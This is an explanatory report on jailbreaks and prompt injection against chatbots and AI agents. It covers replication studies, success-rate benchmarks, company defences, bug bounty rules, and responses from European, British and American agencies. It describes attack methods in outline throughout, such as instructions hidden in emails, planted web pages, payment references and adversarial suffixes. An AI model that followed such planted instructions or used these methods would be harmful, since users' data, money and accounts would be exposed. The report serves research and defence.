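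HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, and no defence stopped every attack. Larger models were not generally harder to attack, whereas Anthropic found in 2022 that safety-trained models became harder to attack as they grew. Anthropic had compared models from one company that were trained in the same way, while HarmBench compared models from many makers, so both findings may be right. HarmBench also took only one reply to each test prompt, with the models on their least random setting, so its attack success rates can be compared with one another but underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

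### Repeating the old attacks

Experiments on commercial chatbots are hard to repeat because companies often change their models without saying so. Shen and colleagues could show that jailbreaks stopped working on GPT-3.5 between June and November 2023 only because OpenAI had kept dated versions available. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) note in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that even dated versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies to the same prompt at the setting that should remove randomness.

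The largest replication so far supports the published success rates better than StrongREJECT might suggest. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn papers into working code and repeated 30 attacks, with the original model, requests and type of judge wherever possible. On average, the repeated attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. Individual results differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

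Four of the attacks came from papers first posted in the last three months of 2023. Their success rates went from 62% to 64%, 41.6% to 42%, 58.9% to 72.4%, and 94% to 86%. The older rates were therefore not caused by quirks in one laboratory's software.

Two features of the study make the close match less impressive. When a repeated attack scored more than ten points below the paper's result, the team had an agent look for mistakes and improve the code, but the team didn't do the same for attacks that scored above it. This raised the average. The team also copied the original judges as closely as it could, so a judge that counted nonsense as success in 2023 would do so again. The study shows that others can get the same numbers with the same method, but it can't show that the numbers measure harm.

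It also showed how much the papers had left out. For five attacks, the agents worked once from the paper alone and once with the researchers' published code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, because the code contained details such as when to retry.

### One attack, many rates

Most attacks have settings that the attacker can change, such as the role a prompt uses or the number of rounds of rewriting, and papers tend to lead with the success rate for the best combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two attacks on small open models with 100 HarmBench requests and reported the whole range of rates. It tried nine versions of a 2023 attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and 36 versions of a 2024 attack that teaches the target model a private code.

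| Attack and model | Best version | Average version | At least one version worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Private code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Private code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The usual headline figure, the one for the best version, exaggerates how well the attack typically works, by a factor of five for the private code on Mistral. It also understates what an attacker could achieve by trying every version. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend publishing all three numbers. Their last column, for trying every version, has the weakness that Chouldechova and colleagues identified. Trying 36 versions also means making 36 attempts, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone. Still, the results explain how a 2023 paper could report its own test accurately and mislead readers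 about the attack.

Later work has also clarified why jailbreaks transferred so unevenly between models in 2023. Zou and colleagues had suspected that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because they had developed them on Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Angell and colleagues tested this idea by running 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open models and measuring how similarly each pair of models represented ordinary text internally. Pairs with very similar representations always shared many weaknesses, while less similar pairs varied in how many they shared. They then trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests only. After this training, jailbreaks made on the imitators worked better on the imitated models.

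This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation, including for the low rate on Claude 2, although Angell and colleagues could not test it on ChatGPT itself.

### Has the field made progress?

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than poor measurement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the attacks on image classifiers that the field studied before. Carlini is one of the four authors, and he and Javier Rando work at Anthropic.

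Their best evidence is the older problem of attacks on image classifiers. Researchers agreed that an attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, and that an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Everyone could therefore measure success in the same way, and software could search efficiently for the worst case. The problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

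Chatbots lack all these advantages. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. There is no agreed limit on what a user may type, so it is unclear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence makes it print harmful text but reveals no new weakness. The strongest attacks often come from people, so a company can't run a program that finds the worst case and then train against it. Scores from automatic judges can also mislead, because a defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly when both miss the same harmful replies.

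Rando and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers and never needs to give the right one. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look innocent on their own. Another objection is that newer models are harder to break. They accept that this may be true on average but say the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful answers under attack. They advise researchers either to demonstrate a clear and immediate danger or to study a narrower problem with exact rules.

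Other researchers criticise the field for assuming attackers who are too powerful. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers accept attacks that begin with privileged access to a model and reject imperfect defences. Their main example is a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse evades software that detects snooping in hospital records. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the software's internals and, even in the version with partial information, 30% of a week's requests for records, which came to more than 24,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140 requests in a week and would have to infer the rest correctly. Anyone with access to the software's internals could probably bypass it entirely.

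One view is that researchers should consider the whole system in which a model runs. An attacker usually has to study a model by sending it many unusual queries, and a company can notice these and block the sender. On this view, a defence that catches most attackers early can be worth having even if the model itself stays vulnerable.

This criticism applies to some of the evidence from 2022 and 2023 much more than to the rest. A company could notice an account that asked the same forbidden question 392 times, but not Zou and colleagues' search, which ran on open models before the team sent anything to ChatGPT. Goodside and the Reddit users had no special access, and an attacker could plant a web page like Greshake and colleagues' without even having an account. The most influential attacks on chatbots were realistic about access but less realistic about harm, since few researchers checked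 whether an answer would help a criminal.

The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because monitoring can make successful attacks rare even if the model itself remains easy to break. That may be enough protection when the main risk is embarrassment to the chatbot's maker, but it is less reassuring when a single detailed answer could help someone build a weapon.

### Models in 2026

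Fang and colleagues repeated 30 attacks, running each on ten models with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, so their results compare older and newer models under the same conditions.

| Model | Average success of 30 attacks | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

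Models have resisted attacks better on average since 2023. Six of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-5.1 and half of them never worked on gpt-oss-120b, while even the weakest succeeded half the time on GPT-3.5. But the best attack on GPT-5.1 did nearly as well as the best on GPT-3.5. Rando and colleagues described this pattern of clear gains on average and little change in the worst case.

The averages probably also make the newer models look safer than they are. Nearly all the attacks came from papers whose representative tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so GPT-5.1 mostly faced attacks not designed for it. AdvBench has been public since July 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models to refuse its requests. However, GPT-4o may have counted some useless answers as harmful, which would make models look less safe than they are. The test did not cover models released after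 GPT-5.1.

Published attacks now take less effort to use. In 2023, copying a jailbreak from Reddit was easy, but reproducing a technique from an academic paper took some programming skill. Fang and colleagues' agents have since turned papers into working attacks without human help, taking an average of 28 minutes per paper.

A separate test, also led by Carsten Maple, found much lower success rates. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, published its first complete results in 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The team sent each request first in plain words and then in jailbroken forms, and reported results for eleven known types of attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbroken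 ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the team calls the resilience gap.

Subtracting the plain-request rate allows for answers the models would have given anyway, but the benchmark's low figure doesn't mean that jailbreaks have nearly stopped working. It covers only ordinary single-message attacks, and it averages their results instead of counting the most successful attack on each request. The team also found that its automatic judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so the problem Souly and colleagues identified in 2024 persists.

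The gap varied widely between models. It was about 21 points for the three smallest, which have 31 billion parameters or fewer. The five larger models had an unweighted average gap of about zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Because there were so few models, the team treats the effect of size as tentative.

A negative gap does not necessarily mean that a model is safe, either. The model may fail to understand a disguised request, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak regardless of the request, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do in November 2023.

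## How did the companies respond?

The quickest response was to block attacks already in circulation. OpenAI did this in late 2023 with a change to GPT-3.5, after which most shared jailbreaks stopped working. Companies also recruited experts to attack their models before release and paid outsiders who reported flaws. Changing how they trained models and limiting what an assistant could do with its owner's accounts took longer.

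### Blocking known attacks

The maker of a chatbot can respond to a jailbreak by screening messages for the wording of the attack, or by training the model on the attack paired with a refusal. It can't point to the part of the model that caused the jailbreak, so it can't correct the cause the way a patch corrects faulty code in ordinary software, which stops attackers from exploiting the same fault in updated copies.

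Screening is fast and stops people who copy a prompt from a website, but Shen and colleagues found that an attacker can often get round it by editing the prompt.

Retraining goes further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model it released in March 2023, most of the examples used were real messages from users who had consented. Software and human reviewers sorted these by the kind of content requested. OpenAI added prompts from its own testers and paid people to try to get round the rules it wanted the model to follow. To reduce the number of successful jailbreaks, it also drew on records of how people had used its earlier models. Hobbyists who tried DAN on ChatGPT that winter therefore probably helped to train GPT-4. OpenAI conceded that training on attacks "does not fully solve the problem".

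Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain why repeating this cycle can't give a guarantee. They borrow an argument about software testing from the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number of routes through a program, so 30 branches can produce more than a billion. Testers try a sample and infer that the rest work correctly, but that inference depends on how the errors are distributed, which nobody knows. A chatbot accepts any text, so testers cover an even smaller share of the possible cases.

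People rely every day on programs that nobody has tested completely, so the more important difference between programs and chatbots is what happens after someone finds a fault. A programmer can read the code, see why it failed and look for the same mistake elsewhere. A company that retrains a chatbot on examples of an attack can't be sure that the model will treat related attacks the same way. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a later edition of the GPT-4 card that the model sometimes let users generate images from requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues had reported the same weakness with Base64 in July 2023.

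Screening a model's replies can likewise make attacks harder but not rule them out. Spelda and Stritecky cite a proof that no filter can correctly decide in every case whether an output is harmful, but they also cite evidence from 2025 that filters trained on synthetic examples make jailbreaking harder.

### Testing before release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside testers the same month. More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and cybersecurity. They tested early versions of the model with few safeguards and later ones with more. According to the Financial Times (2023), each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, and most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model before launch.

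OpenAI's expert testers could judge things that Anthropic's crowdworkers could not, such as whether an answer about a dangerous chemical was correct. But OpenAI acknowledged that most of these experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of recruiting them favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. It had also built and tested its safeguards mainly in English.

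The card shows what OpenAI looked for much better than it shows how well the model resisted attacks. OpenAI did not publish how many of the testers' attacks succeeded, and it chose the printed examples to illustrate particular problems. The card also did not cover fine-tuning by customers, which Qi and colleagues used in October 2023 to undo GPT-3.5's safety training. The testers who spoke to the *Financial Times* were worried about plugins, which would connect the model to outside sources. Testing the model alone could not show whether plugins were safe, and within weeks Rehberger had used a web page to steal email through ChatGPT's plugins.

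Microsoft said in August 2023 that it had tested GPT-4 and Bing Chat separately. Its own experts attacked the model before the company built the chatbot, and dozens of people then spent hundreds of hours attacking the whole search service before launch. A day after launch, Kevin Liu got the chatbot to print its confidential rules. Microsoft did not publish its testers' findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers missed this leak or judged it tolerable.

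Microsoft's most useful lesson was that testers have to make several attempts, because a prompt that fails once may work the next time. The company also asked testers to act as ordinary users, not only as attackers, since Bing Chat could produce harmful content without an attack. This made red teaming a broader but less specific check on quality than it had been in computer security.

Google's account shows the influence of published research most clearly. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, wrote in July that one of the main duties of Google's AI red team was to adapt research and try it against real products. Their list of attacks links to the 2020 preprint on extracting text from GPT-2 and to two from February 2023, on indirect prompt injection and on tampering with web-scale data. In one of their scenarios, an attacker buys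 expired domain names to change what a model learns about a politician, much as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had described. In another, a fraudster hides an instruction in an email, in white text the victim doesn't see, telling the model that screens the inbox to classify the message as legitimate.

Two preprints from February, one led by Google's own researchers, had entered the company's test plan within five months. The results of the tests are less clear. Fabian and Crisp called the early results "highly successful", but their examples are invented, and they gave no success rates and named no product that the team had broken into. They warned that some attacks "may not have simple fixes". Google's red team had known since at least July about the kind of attack that someone used against Bard through a shared document that autumn.

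### Paying for reports

Software companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. OpenAI (2023) announced one on 11 April, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. The programme does not pay for jailbreaks, and its rules give DAN as an example. OpenAI directs such reports to a feedback form instead. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quoted OpenAI's explanation on the day of the launch. OpenAI said that safety problems in a model do not fit a bounty programme because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and dealing with them often takes substantial research.

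The reasoning for leaving jailbreaks out of bug bounties is sound. A bounty works when the company can reproduce a fault, recognise duplicate reports, and stop paying once it has fixed the fault. The same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. It is also unclear whether the 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection should count as 1,405 flaws, as 131 (one for each cluster), or as two (the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed). If a company paid for every prompt, people could earn money by rewording old ones.

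But the exclusion meant that the people who had found most of the jailbreaks could earn nothing by reporting them privately, while a post on Reddit or Twitter brought them attention.

Microsoft and Google opened wider bug bounty schemes in October 2023. *Introducing the Microsoft AI Bug Bounty Program featuring the AI-powered Bing experience* (Miyashita, 2023) offered up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's chatbot and image generator. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program*, Microsoft would pay for getting Bing to reveal its internal prompts, but not for prompt injections whose results only the attacker saw. Liu's February trick might therefore have earned a reward under the new scheme.

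Google (2023) published its rules on 26 October and drew the lines more finely than the other two companies.

| What the attacker does | Does Google pay? |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a chatbot in his own session | No |
| Plants instructions, invisible to the victim, that change the victim's account | Yes |
| Gets a product to reveal its system prompt | Only if the prompt contains sensitive information |
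| Recovers text from the training data | Only if the text is sensitive and not public |
| Tampers with training data or installs a backdoor | Only if the model's output then changes a victim's account or data |

Google's test is whether an attack harms someone other than the attacker. This matches Willison's reasons for separating prompt injection from jailbreaking, and it gives researchers a clear idea of what to look for. The test works less well for memorised text. Nasr and colleagues could prove that ChatGPT had memorised a passage only by finding the same passage on the public web, and Google would not pay for public text. A researcher with equally good evidence against a Google model could have struggled to show that the finding qualified for a reward, even though the same attack might also release private text that nobody could check.

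SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* put Google's total payments for AI flaws at just over $430,000 by October 2025, while the company paid more than $12 million for flaws of all kinds in 2022 alone. The 2025 program still excluded jailbreaks, as well as prompt injections that affect only the content a model generates. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* had earlier announced grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to rate their impact and identify duplicate reports. Those two problems had kept jailbreaks out of the bounties.

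OpenAI avoided those problems by paying for a narrower result. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of a fixed set of biology and chemistry questions, each in a new conversation, without triggering its moderation system. Any applicant could tell what counted as success, and OpenAI had to pay the top prize only once.

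In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a permanent scheme for reporting safety problems. It pays for reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks remain excluded. The 50% rule makes reports easy to check, but it leaves out attacks that could do a lot of damage. For example, a planted page that took over one agent in ten would not qualify, even though it would affect about 100 people if 1,000 people's agents read it.

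### How much notice to give

Responsible disclosure developed around software bugs that could be fixed. Whoever finds a bug usually gives the software's maker a deadline, often 90 days, and publishes when it passes, whether or not a fix is ready. This gives the maker time to fix the bug and a reason to do it before the deadline.

Researchers in 2023 still reported vulnerabilities privately but differed on how long to wait before publishing. Nasr and colleagues followed the software custom almost exactly, telling OpenAI about the repeated-word trick at the end of August and publishing 90 days later. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same week they published. Shen and colleagues reported their results to four model makers, and only one had replied by the time they submitted their paper. The HackAPrompt organisers told their sponsors, who included OpenAI, before releasing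 the prompts.

These choices make more sense given what the companies could have done with the time. OpenAI could block requests for endless repetition within 90 days, although the memorised text would still be in the model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could block the particular suffixes that Zou and colleagues had found, but three months would not have been enough to develop a defence against the method, since nobody had one three years later. The makers of image lists were in the best position because they could fix the flaw by publishing fingerprints of their pictures, so disclosure worked there as it does for software.

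A bug in one company's program is usually that company's problem, but the suffixes worked on models from several companies, including some the researchers had not contacted. Meta also could not recall the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises its release, which it "aims" to do within 90 days. Under the usual custom, researchers can publish after 90 days even if the company objects.

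### Changing the model and the product

OpenAI also tried to make GPT-4 better at deciding what to refuse. During training, a second copy of GPT-4 used written criteria to classify the model's replies as proper refusals, evasive refusals, forbidden content or safe answers, and OpenAI rewarded the model accordingly. To keep it from refusing too much, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that looked nearly the same, and rewarded GPT-4 for answering those.

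OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It measured this on its own test prompts, so the figure is a poor measure of how GPT-4 would respond to a determined attacker. Four months later, Zou and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with nearly half of their harmful instructions by adding suffixes to them.

None of this training addressed prompt injection, where a request may be harmless but come from a source the model shouldn't obey. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace, who had published the "universal triggers" of 2019, proposed an instruction hierarchy to address it. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, then the user's message, then text from outside tools such as web searches. The researchers wrote training examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as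 if the conflicting text were not there. If a web page contained an order to forward the user's email, for example, the right answer was the one the model would have given without that order. They also trained the model to follow lower-ranked text that was compatible with the instructions above it.

Wallace and colleagues reported that the trained model also resisted kinds of attack that they had left out of the training, a better result than blocking known wording could produce. But the model learns the hierarchy from examples, and the software does not enforce it. The hierarchy works only if the model can identify the rank of each piece of text, and Ye and colleagues showed in 2026 that style could still outweigh the tags in one of OpenAI's newer models. The hierarchy also can't help when the attacker writes the top-ranked text, the system prompt, as any customer who builds on the model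 can do. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI had called hostile system prompts one of the most effective ways to break the model.

Developers who built products on other companies' models needed advice that didn't depend on the model resisting attacks. In August 2023, OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its list of common website flaws, published a list of ten risks for LLM applications. Volunteers proposed and voted on the entries, so the ranking, which put prompt injection first, reflects their judgement and not a count of incidents. Two other entries cover what makes an injection dangerous. "Insecure output handling" means trusting a model's reply too much, as in the application that ran part of the reply as code and exposed its secret key. "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools or permissions than its job requires, which let Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant email planted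 text to its owner's contacts.

OWASP's list gave companies a shared vocabulary while researchers were still using "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The list also spread quickly among security companies. TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities* reported that by that October, OWASP and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, had named prompt injection the most common vulnerability in generative AI.

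Companies later built limits of this kind into assistants. OpenAI designed Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details. A planted instruction could still mislead the model, but the user then had a chance to stop the resulting action. This protection depends on the user's attention, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may not read the next one closely. It also doesn't prevent false summaries, because summarising a page requires no approval.

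No major company claims to have solved prompt injection. In October 2025, when OpenAI launched its browser, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. Members of Microsoft's red team were slightly more hopeful. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and his coauthors as expecting prompt injection to end up like the buffer overflow, "though not eliminated entirely, now largely mitigated". In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which can let an attacker take control.

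The comparison with buffer overflows is encouraging because layers of protection made them much harder to exploit. But a buffer has a fixed size, so software can check whether the data fits. No equivalent check exists for whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction. The layers around the model may improve as much as Siva Kumar and his coauthors hope without removing the weakness in the model.

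### Protection for outside researchers

Companies' own tests missed flaws that outsiders then found, so it matters whether outsiders can look for them safely. Someone testing a chatbot's refusals has to send it forbidden requests, often thousands of them. These look much like a criminal's messages, so OpenAI warns, suspends and, in severe cases, bans users who repeatedly send them, according to the GPT-4 system card.

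In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service discouraged independent research by prohibiting the behaviour that safety tests require. Researchers therefore risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. Researchers would need both promises because a company that couldn't sue them could still lock them out halfway through an experiment. The group suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help vouch for researchers, which would address the companies' fair concern that criminals could claim to be doing research.

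OpenAI has met part of this demand. Its bounty rules extend safe harbour, or protection for people who follow the rules, to research on model flaws that it won't pay for. To be protected, researchers must accept OpenAI's conditions, including its control over when they may publish. OpenAI's paid jailbreak contests are open only to applicants it accepts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) went further, calling for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, for companies to accept reports of a much wider range of problems and legally protect the people who report them, and for a shared system to pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies' models. The evidence from 2023 especially supports the last proposal, because a researcher who finds an attack like Zou and colleagues' still has to work out which companies to warn, contact each one separately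 and accept each one's terms.

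## How did governments respond, and was research the cause?

Between March 2023 and January 2024, a police agency, several cybersecurity agencies and a standards institute published accounts of jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the same period, the White House, the British government and the European Union worked on much broader rules for AI. Several of the agencies cited the researchers and hobbyists whose findings they used. The political documents rarely cite anyone, and other events explain some of them better than the research does.

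Research can shape what an official document contains without being the reason officials wrote it. An official might learn about prompt injection from a preprint but write about it only because millions of people had started using ChatGPT. Influence on content is documented if officials cite or credit the research. It is plausible if they use ideas that researchers had already published but don't give a source. It is unsupported if neither is true, or if the dates rule it out.

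### Warnings from police and cybersecurity agencies

Europol, the European Union's police agency, had its specialists in fraud, terrorism, cybercrime and other fields test how criminals might use ChatGPT. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), dated 27 March, reports the results. The specialists had worked with GPT-3.5, and when they checked GPT-4, released that month, every criminal use they had identified still worked and some answers were more advanced. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was much better at refusing, but the two findings are hard to compare because Europol published no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts. Europol kept a longer version of the report for law enforcement.

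Europol devoted a chapter to common tricks for getting around the safeguards, such as asking for the answer as computer code or in the voice of a fictional character. It described DAN as one of the most powerful, but said no working version was available at the time. Its specialists also found it trivial to obtain malicious code by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps.

In its footnotes, Europol cited a *Washington Post* article of 14 February for DAN, the security companies Check Point and WithSecure for criminal uses, and OpenAI's own documents for the safeguards. It cited no academic papers on jailbreaks. The main ones, by Liu and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, were not published until May and July. The footnotes therefore document the influence of public jailbreakers on Europol, which reached the police through a newspaper in about six weeks. The claim that university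 research also influenced Europol is unsupported.

Europol also said it was writing because of the public attention ChatGPT was receiving. Three days later, the Hawaii Department of Law Enforcement repeated that explanation in *The Criminal Use of ChatGPT* (2023). Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT had told its specialists was already on the internet, but argued that the chatbot would save a beginner time.

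Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) provides the clearest case of research reaching a government. Its *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), a formal cybersecurity warning first issued in German on 18 July, credits academia with raising the flaw in February 2023 and cites the preprint by Greshake and colleagues, who coined the term "indirect prompt injection". BSI adds that it had already covered the attack in a general paper on language models, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), published on 3 May, little more than two months after the preprint.

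The researchers also claim credit. CISPA, the German research centre where some of them worked, has written that their first report led BSI to publish a position paper. Christoph Endres, one of Greshake's co-authors, said in lecture slides that the July warning was based on their research. He also credited their research for prompt injection's top place on OWASP's list of risks, and mentioned that Greshake was on the team that wrote the list. CISPA and Endres both have an interest in making these claims, but BSI's own citation supports the one about the warning.

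The July warning also shows the influence of work that BSI did not credit. BSI listed possible consequences and said that all of them were based on working demonstrations. Some match what Greshake's team did to Bing Chat. Others, such as leaking a conversation through an external image or summarising a victim's recent emails, resemble the attacks on ChatGPT that Samoilenko and Rehberger had published in the spring, but BSI's short bibliography names neither man. Another, in which an attacker takes over the computer that runs an autonomous agent, goes beyond anything in the preprint.

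BSI said it issued its warning when it did because demonstrations were appearing online increasingly often and companies were rapidly building language models into their products. It had reproduced some of the attacks itself and judged the rest credible. It gave no success rates and said that estimating the effort and damage involved would require analysing the particular system. Greshake and colleagues had not measured success rates either, but their single successes were enough for a government to act on because the question was whether the attack was possible.

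BSI called the weakness intrinsic to the technology and knew of no reliable defence that didn't make the product much less useful. It advised developers to keep the model away from untrusted sources, give it only the powers the task required, and have a person approve critical actions. But it warned that a hijacked chatbot may be able to persuade the user to approve them. In a statement to the German parliament, BSI named indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and privacy attacks among the weaknesses of language models.

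The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two posts on 30 August 2023. One of them, *Thinking about the security of AI systems* by Martin R, linked to three pieces of evidence from that year: Willison's account of Bing Chat's strange behaviour; a researcher's theft of a secret key from MathGPT, an application that ran a model's output as code; and the preprint by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues on tampering with web-scale training data. Martin R credited the preprint with showing that the attack was feasible. The NCSC had already covered data poisoning in its general principles for machine learning, so the preprint gave it reason to take a known risk more seriously.

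The other post, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, mentions research suggesting that a language model inherently can't tell an instruction from the data supplied with it, but links to no paper. For attacks, it relies on a Reddit thread about Bing and a software company's blog. It then describes an imagined bank with a customer chatbot. An attacker sends a customer a payment request with a prompt injection hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether he is spending more this month, the chatbot reads the reference and sends his money to the attacker.

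The example is hypothetical, but it has the same structure as the attacks Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated: a stranger's text, an innocent question and a tool that can do damage. It also made the danger clear to a banker, which a chatbot repeating a joke phrase or talking like a pirate could not. Influence on the NCSC is documented, but much of it came from blogs and public forums, where prompt injection had first become known.

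### Standards and technical guidance

NIST began work on a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning well before ChatGPT and published an early draft in 2019. It published a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), on 8 March 2023, asked readers to report the latest attacks, and accepted comments until 30 September. The year's most important jailbreak papers came out during that period.

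The final version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) followed in January. It added "generative models" and "large language model" to the keywords, where the draft had only "chatbot". Its account of indirect prompt injection cites Greshake and colleagues for nearly every attack it describes, including the false claim about Einstein's Nobel Prize. It sorts handwritten jailbreaks under the two headings Wei and colleagues had proposed six months earlier, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, with DAN as an example. It also explains how attacks developed on open models can transfer to closed ones.

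Vassilev and colleagues also added abuse to the categories of availability, integrity and privacy, which gave jailbreaks a category that fit them. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 therefore changed the framework as well as supplying examples for it.

The influence of research is documented throughout, partly because researchers wrote the document. Of its four authors, Vassilev worked at NIST, Alina Oprea at Northeastern University, and the other two at Robust Intelligence, which sold protection for AI systems. The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), added an author from the US AI Safety Institute. Such borrowing is normal for a technical standard, so NIST's citations are evidence that specialists found the research useful, but not that it persuaded anyone outside the field.

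Vassilev and colleagues cautioned that some published attacks are not practical enough to threaten real systems, and that papers on defences often cannot be compared because they start from different assumptions. They also stated that the guidance is voluntary and has no legal force.

In late November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, issued joint guidelines for secure AI system development, which agencies in more than a dozen other countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and maintenance. They list prompt injection and data poisoning among the threats that set AI apart from other software, and advise developers to release a model only after security testing such as red teaming. Most of the advice is ordinary security practice, such as checking suppliers and logging what a system does. The NCSC had cited Willison and Carlini on the same two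 threats three months earlier, so a link to the research is likely, but the guidelines don't trace the threats to particular studies.

### The White House

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the commitments concern the flaws that hobbyists and researchers had been exposing. The companies agreed to have internal and external red teams attack their models before release, with attention to misuse and national security risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They agreed to share information about attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who reported weaknesses, and said they expected some to remain even after thorough red teaming.

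Zou and colleagues published their automated jailbreaks six days after the commitments, so their paper can't have caused them. It can't have influenced the companies privately during the negotiations either, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic learned of the methods only in the week of publication. The two events were so close together that later readers could easily get their order wrong.

Earlier evidence may have influenced the commitments. By July, newspapers had been reporting on jailbreaks for months, and the White House had already agreed to support the public attack on eight companies' models at DEF CON in August. But some signatories were already doing some of what they promised. Anthropic had published a large red-teaming study in 2022, and OpenAI had described its outside red team in March and run a bug bounty since April, although the bounty did not pay for jailbreaks. In this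 respect, company practice shaped the policy at least as much as outside research did. Bounties for AI flaws were newer to some of the other signatories, and Microsoft and Google opened their programs to such flaws in October.

The commitments were unenforceable, and most covered only future models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore largely did not apply to the chatbots that people were jailbreaking at the time.

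President Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to hand over the results of their red-team tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, several times what outsiders estimated OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The order also instructed NIST to write guidelines for red teaming.

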